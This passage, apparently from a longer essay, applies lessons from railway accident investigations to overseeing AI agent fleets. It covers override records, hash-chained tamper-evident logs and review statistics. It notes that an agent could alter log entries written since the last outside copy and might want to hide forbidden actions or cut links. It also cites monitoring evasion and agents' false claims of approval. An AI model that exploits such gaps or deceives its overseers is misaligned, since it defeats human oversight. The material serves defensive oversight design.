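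An attacker also gains little from a false stop if the engineer can confirm within a minute that it was false and lift it with a properly authenticated command. Quick recovery protects robotaxis less well, because stalled cars do harm within minutes, so a command that stops them all needs stronger proof than one that pauses work on a database.

### When agents lose contact

An attacker, a broken cable or a failed coordinator can all leave agents without instructions. What they should do depends on which link has failed:

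| Lost link | What still works | What the agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to gate | Commands already on their way | Send nothing new and wait |
| Agent to coordinator | The gate and the engineer's stop button | Finish the current job, then take no other |
| Engineer to gate | The gate's own checks | Work until the current leases lapse |

Letting leases lapse is the best default because it doesn't require sending a message. The gate could require a signal from the control room every few minutes and stop renewing leases if none arrives. But an agent partway through work that is dangerous to leave half done should finish safely. For example, when agent 88 files its plan for moving the order database, the gate could pre-approve a lease that covers switching the remaining programs to the new server but not deleting the old data.

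Some work has to continue within limits. A car without a connection still has to leave the traffic lane, and an agent that cools a server room can't just stop. The cooling agent could hold the last approved temperature for an hour, with no authority to change it and a simple thermostat as a backup. Trains on the Cambrian line also kept running while technicians looked for the missing speed limits. Signallers and drivers used spoken and written instructions until 15:50, which was slower but didn't rely on the failed system.

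Agents also need to know how long to wait before they conclude that the link has gone. Suppose the coordinator sends each of the 200 agents a signal every ten seconds, and 1% of signals get lost at random:

| Agents stop after | Average time between false alarms in the fleet | Actions the fleet takes before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| One missed signal | 5 seconds | 1,000 |
| Three in a row | 14 hours | 3,000 |
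| Four in a row | 58 days | 4,000 |

Three or four missed signals look like a reasonable limit before an agent stops. But real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false alarms will be more frequent than if each loss were independent, and many agents may stop together. When the link returns, they should reconnect at slightly different times so that 200 requests don't reach the gate at once.

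Losing contact must never let an agent do something the gate would forbid online. Otherwise, an attacker would have a reason to cut the link, and so might the agent. The gate should therefore set the offline permissions while the link still works.

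## Recording and reviewing overrides

A company can't tell which overrides were wrong unless it knows what the overseer saw and why she decided to override. Accidents reveal only some of the wrong ones, so the company has to record its overrides and review them.

### What railways record

On German signalling panels like the one at Bad Aibling, a counter advances each time a signaller uses certain auxiliary controls, including the substitute signal. The signaller has to account for each use on a form. If the last reading on the form is 412 and the counter shows 414, two uses are missing from the form.

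After the collision, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung (BEU) used the form to rule out routine use of the substitute signal. The signal had been used only two other times on that stretch of line in three months, both for a broken-down train. But the signaller on duty that morning filled in the form only after the collision, from memory, when a manager told him to. The form is good evidence of how often the signal was used, but the reasons it gives depend on the writer's honesty and memory.

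Other railway records have gaps too:

| Record | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | How often someone used a control | Who used it and why |
| Seal on a control | Someone has opened it since the last check | Who, when and how often |
| Train register | What the signaller wrote about each train | Whether it was true |
| Fault book | Which faults staff reported | Faults that nobody reported |
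| Voice recording | Whom the signaller called and what he said | What he could see |
| Recorder on the train | Speed and braking | What happened in the signal box |

A seal is a tag or wire that someone has to break to reach the control. It works only if someone checks it and replaces it after each use, which evidently didn't happen on the locomotive at Wootton Bassett.

Recorder clocks can also be wrong. At Bad Aibling, the clock on one train's recorder was off by almost three minutes and the other by just over one. The signaller made his first emergency call 36 seconds before the collision, so uncorrected times could have put the two events in the wrong order. Investigators corrected the times and compared them with a second recorder on each train. They also had the power company's record of the short circuit, timed by a radio-controlled clock.

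About 700 plans of the signalling installation existed, but nobody at DB Netz knew why the panel's lights differed from the standard design. A company should therefore record the reason for every exception to its gate's rules, or its engineers may not know later whether an exception is still needed.

### The record of one override

In the stale-lock example, the engineer let agent 64 restart server C although an old lock was still on. The record could look like this:

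| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who approved it | The engineer on duty, using her own key |
| Which agent | Agent 64, with its model version |
| What the gate refused, and why | A restart of server C, because lease 8841 had left a lock |
| Evidence she saw | Agent 31's program ended at 03:11; no disk writes in the next ten minutes |
| Scope | One restart, setting aside that lock only |
| Expiry | The restart must begin by 03:22:30 |
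| Outcome | Restart began at 03:21:50; the database passed its checks at 03:29 |

The gate can fill in every part of the override record except the operator's evidence. It should also save a copy of the readings on her screen, because the screen may have been wrong. At Bad Aibling, investigators had to test the panel afterwards to work out what the signaller could have seen.

The gate should write the entry before it lets the action through, and refuse the action if it can't. It should add the outcome later as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. If nobody has recorded an outcome within a day, someone should find out what happened. The gate also needs to record the refusals that the engineer upheld, because without them the company can't calculate what share of refusals she overrides.

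### A log that agents can't rewrite

An agent that has done something forbidden may have a reason to hide it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, since those in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

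This may not last, because models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding what happened as part of oversight, so the problem matters after an incident as well as during one. Rein recommends protecting the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical security infrastructure.

Engineers can make changes to a log detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The log works in four steps:

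1. The gate numbers each entry and adds the time.
2. It calculates a fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint together.
3. Every minute, it sends the latest fingerprint to a computer that no agent can reach.
4. A reviewer recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the outside copies.

If an agent altered entry 500, that entry's fingerprint would change, and so would every later one. An agent that controlled the log could recalculate them all, but they would no longer match the copies stored elsewhere. It could still alter entries written since the last copy without being detected, which for the server fleet could mean a minute of entries, or up to 6,000 actions.

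This makes a log tamper-evident, but it doesn't make the entries true or restore what an agent has deleted. The company therefore needs a second copy of the whole log. Agents should have no permission to write to either copy, and the gate should record their requests itself.

Rein advises treating agents' own words as untrusted. If agent 64 writes "the engineer has already approved this" in its request, a model that summarises the log could repeat it as fact. The log should keep an agent's explanation separate from what the gate observed.

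### From records to warnings

Two figures make the log useful as a warning:

override rate = overrides / refusals

wrong share = overrides judged wrong / overrides reviewed

An override is wrong if the gate was right to refuse. Reviewers should also count unsupported overrides, where the engineer lacked good evidence, even if she turned out to be right. Counting these gives an earlier warning of careless overriding. If the gate is right in only 5% of its refusals, an engineer who checks nothing will be wrong in about one override in 20, but all of her overrides will be unsupported. Reviewers should judge her evidence before they see the outcome, because knowing that nothing went wrong makes weak evidence look better.

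Suppose the server fleet's gate refuses 14,000 requests a month. Agents find another way to do most of the refused work, and overseers override 700 refusals, so the override rate is 5%. A reviewer checks a random 300 of the year's 8,400 overrides and finds none wrong.

That sounds reassuring, but if the true wrong share is p, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

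(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

At 95% confidence, the true share could therefore be as high as about 1%, or 84 wrong overrides a year. The limit shrinks in proportion to the number of clean reviews:

| Reviews with no wrong override | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

Only the last row provides enough evidence that wrong releases are below the earlier threshold of one in 1,000. Reviewers can also miss wrong overrides. If they recognise only 80% of them, the limit after 300 clean reviews rises to about 1.2%.

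The company can use reviewers' time better by having them check every override of an irreversible action and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random because the company would learn little about the unreviewed overrides if overseers chose which cases to submit, or if reviewers looked only at those that caused trouble.

### When the override rate rises

A fault in the gate can raise the override rate even when the overseers are working exactly as before. Suppose a faulty update makes the gate wrongly refuse another 1,400 requests in a month, and the overseers check and correctly override all of them. Overrides rise from 700 to 2,100 and refusals from 14,000 to 15,400, so the override rate goes from 5% to 14%. A manager who mistook this for carelessness and told the overseers to override less would only delay legitimate work.

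Breaking the figures down by overseer, rule and date helps to find the cause. If the rate jumps for every overseer on one rule just after an update, the problem is probably in the gate. If it rises for one overseer across many rules, she may be skipping checks, or she may be working the shift with the most faults. Reviewing a sample of her cases should show which.

When counts are small, a sharp rise may be due to chance. If 100 rules each average seven overrides a month, chance alone will double the count for about one of them in a typical month. A fall in overrides isn't always good news either, because staff may have found a way around the gate.

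### Investigating without blame

Britain's RAIB and Germany's BEU investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to decide who is guilty or liable. This gives staff less reason to hide what they did, but not immunity. A court separately tried the signaller in the Bad Aibling accident, and the British regulator, ORR, prosecuted the train operator after Wootton Bassett.

Independence matters because the people who supervise a railway may have contributed to the accident. Until July 2017, Germany's investigation body was partly inside the Federal Railway Authority, the safety regulator. The investigation of the Bad Aibling accident had to examine that regulator's work, including its last inspection of signalling on the line, in 2010. The BEU, which took over the investigation and wrote the report, is a separate authority.

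At the server company, someone outside the team that runs the gate should investigate serious overrides. An engineer who writes "I didn't test the backup" has given the company useful information. If the company punishes her for it, the next engineer will probably claim to have tested the backup even if she didn't. The company can still discipline someone who falsifies a record or deliberately bypasses the gate, but someone other than the investigator should handle that.

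The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face led to something close to a railway accident investigation. According to Perez, the first account described a single system pursuing its test objective too far. METR and Redwood Research then found that agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that the attackers seemed mainly interested in how the automated scorer worked. Detailed records made this correction possible. But OpenAI had requested the investigation and set the dates it covered, which a railway company can't do after an accident.

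### Following a recommendation to closure

An investigation achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In 2013, an internal audit of the regional network that included Bad Aibling found that records of checks were incomplete and that, in 2012, 19 staff had missed compulsory instruction on test emergency calls. The network later provided the missed instruction, but a follow-up in 2014 found that some of the other problems remained.

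Britain has a public procedure for following up recommendations from rail investigations. ORR passes each one to the organisation that can act on it, which must consider it and report back. ORR then gives the recommendation a status and tells the investigators. After the loss of speed limits on the Cambrian lines, a letter from Stewart (2020), who handles recommendations at ORR, listed one of the five recommendations as implemented and four as ongoing. For the first recommendation, a procedure for buying safety-critical software, the letter set out eight dated milestones and the evidence needed to close it, a published industry standard.

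Publishing the standard didn't fully satisfy ORR, which also asked how Network Rail was adopting it, training staff and applying it to existing projects (Stewart, 2023). ORR closed the recommendation while Network Rail was still developing guidance.

Stronger evidence supports the technical fix. The computer that sends movement authorities now keeps temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart. The new version has been in use since May 2022, and tests showed that the original failure no longer occurs, according to Stewart (2024). Because tests can't show that software will always work, ORR relied mainly on an assessment of whether the developers had followed the relevant standards.

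In the same letter, ORR closed the recommendation to share lessons from software failures, after the industry published a library of case studies. The library is weaker evidence, since engineers may not read it. Network Rail had also planned to review how it reports and corrects faults, but ORR didn't mention the result in its stated reasons for closure. Both closures came more than six years after the incident.

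For the server fleet, each finding should have an owner, a deadline and a test agreed in advance. To test the forgotten backup exemption, someone outside the gate team would send a forbidden request.

### What the law asks AI companies to record

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short by railway standards, since the BEU examined almost 11 months of entries in Bad Aibling's fault book. For most systems the Act doesn't list what a log must contain, so a company could comply without recording the evidence an overseer saw.

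Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. They must also investigate it. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This restriction is sensible, because staff on the Cambrian line erased evidence while restoring the service. But a fleet that maintains an ordinary company's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

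California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. Perez describes the American state laws as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose. These laws are aimed mainly at developers, so a company that runs a fleet but does not develop the models may have no duty to report a wrong override.

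These laws also leave out most near misses. Nobody was hurt at Wootton Bassett or on the Cambrian lines, yet both incidents led to full published investigations. California counts some cases without injuries, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the reports are confidential, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised. Other operators will learn much less from them than a signalling engineer can from an accident report.

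### When the reviewer sees more than the public

AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is the company's own model. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

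Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only that version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, like a rail investigator who reads the railway's account without visiting the signal box. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

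*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the kind of access its employees have. With more access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about a different risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

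The new terms let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR say whether the redactions mattered to its findings. The redactions mattered a great deal in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

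This reason is serious because, if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a company's best research methods could increase the risk that the review is meant to assess. Publishing details of monitoring could also help an attacker or an agent avoid it. But secrecy also protects the company from competitors and embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

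In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing more than it had to, assuming it didn't silently leave out the worst. A reviewer with full access can test that assumption, so METR's statement about redactions is valuable, even though readers still have to trust METR.

METR also follows up informally. METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February report, said it expected the public report to change accordingly, and promised another update if the changes affected its opinion. Unlike ORR, it has no legal duty to follow up, and its access depends on agreements with the companies. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. They could then examine a company's override records in full and keep sensitive details out of the published report.
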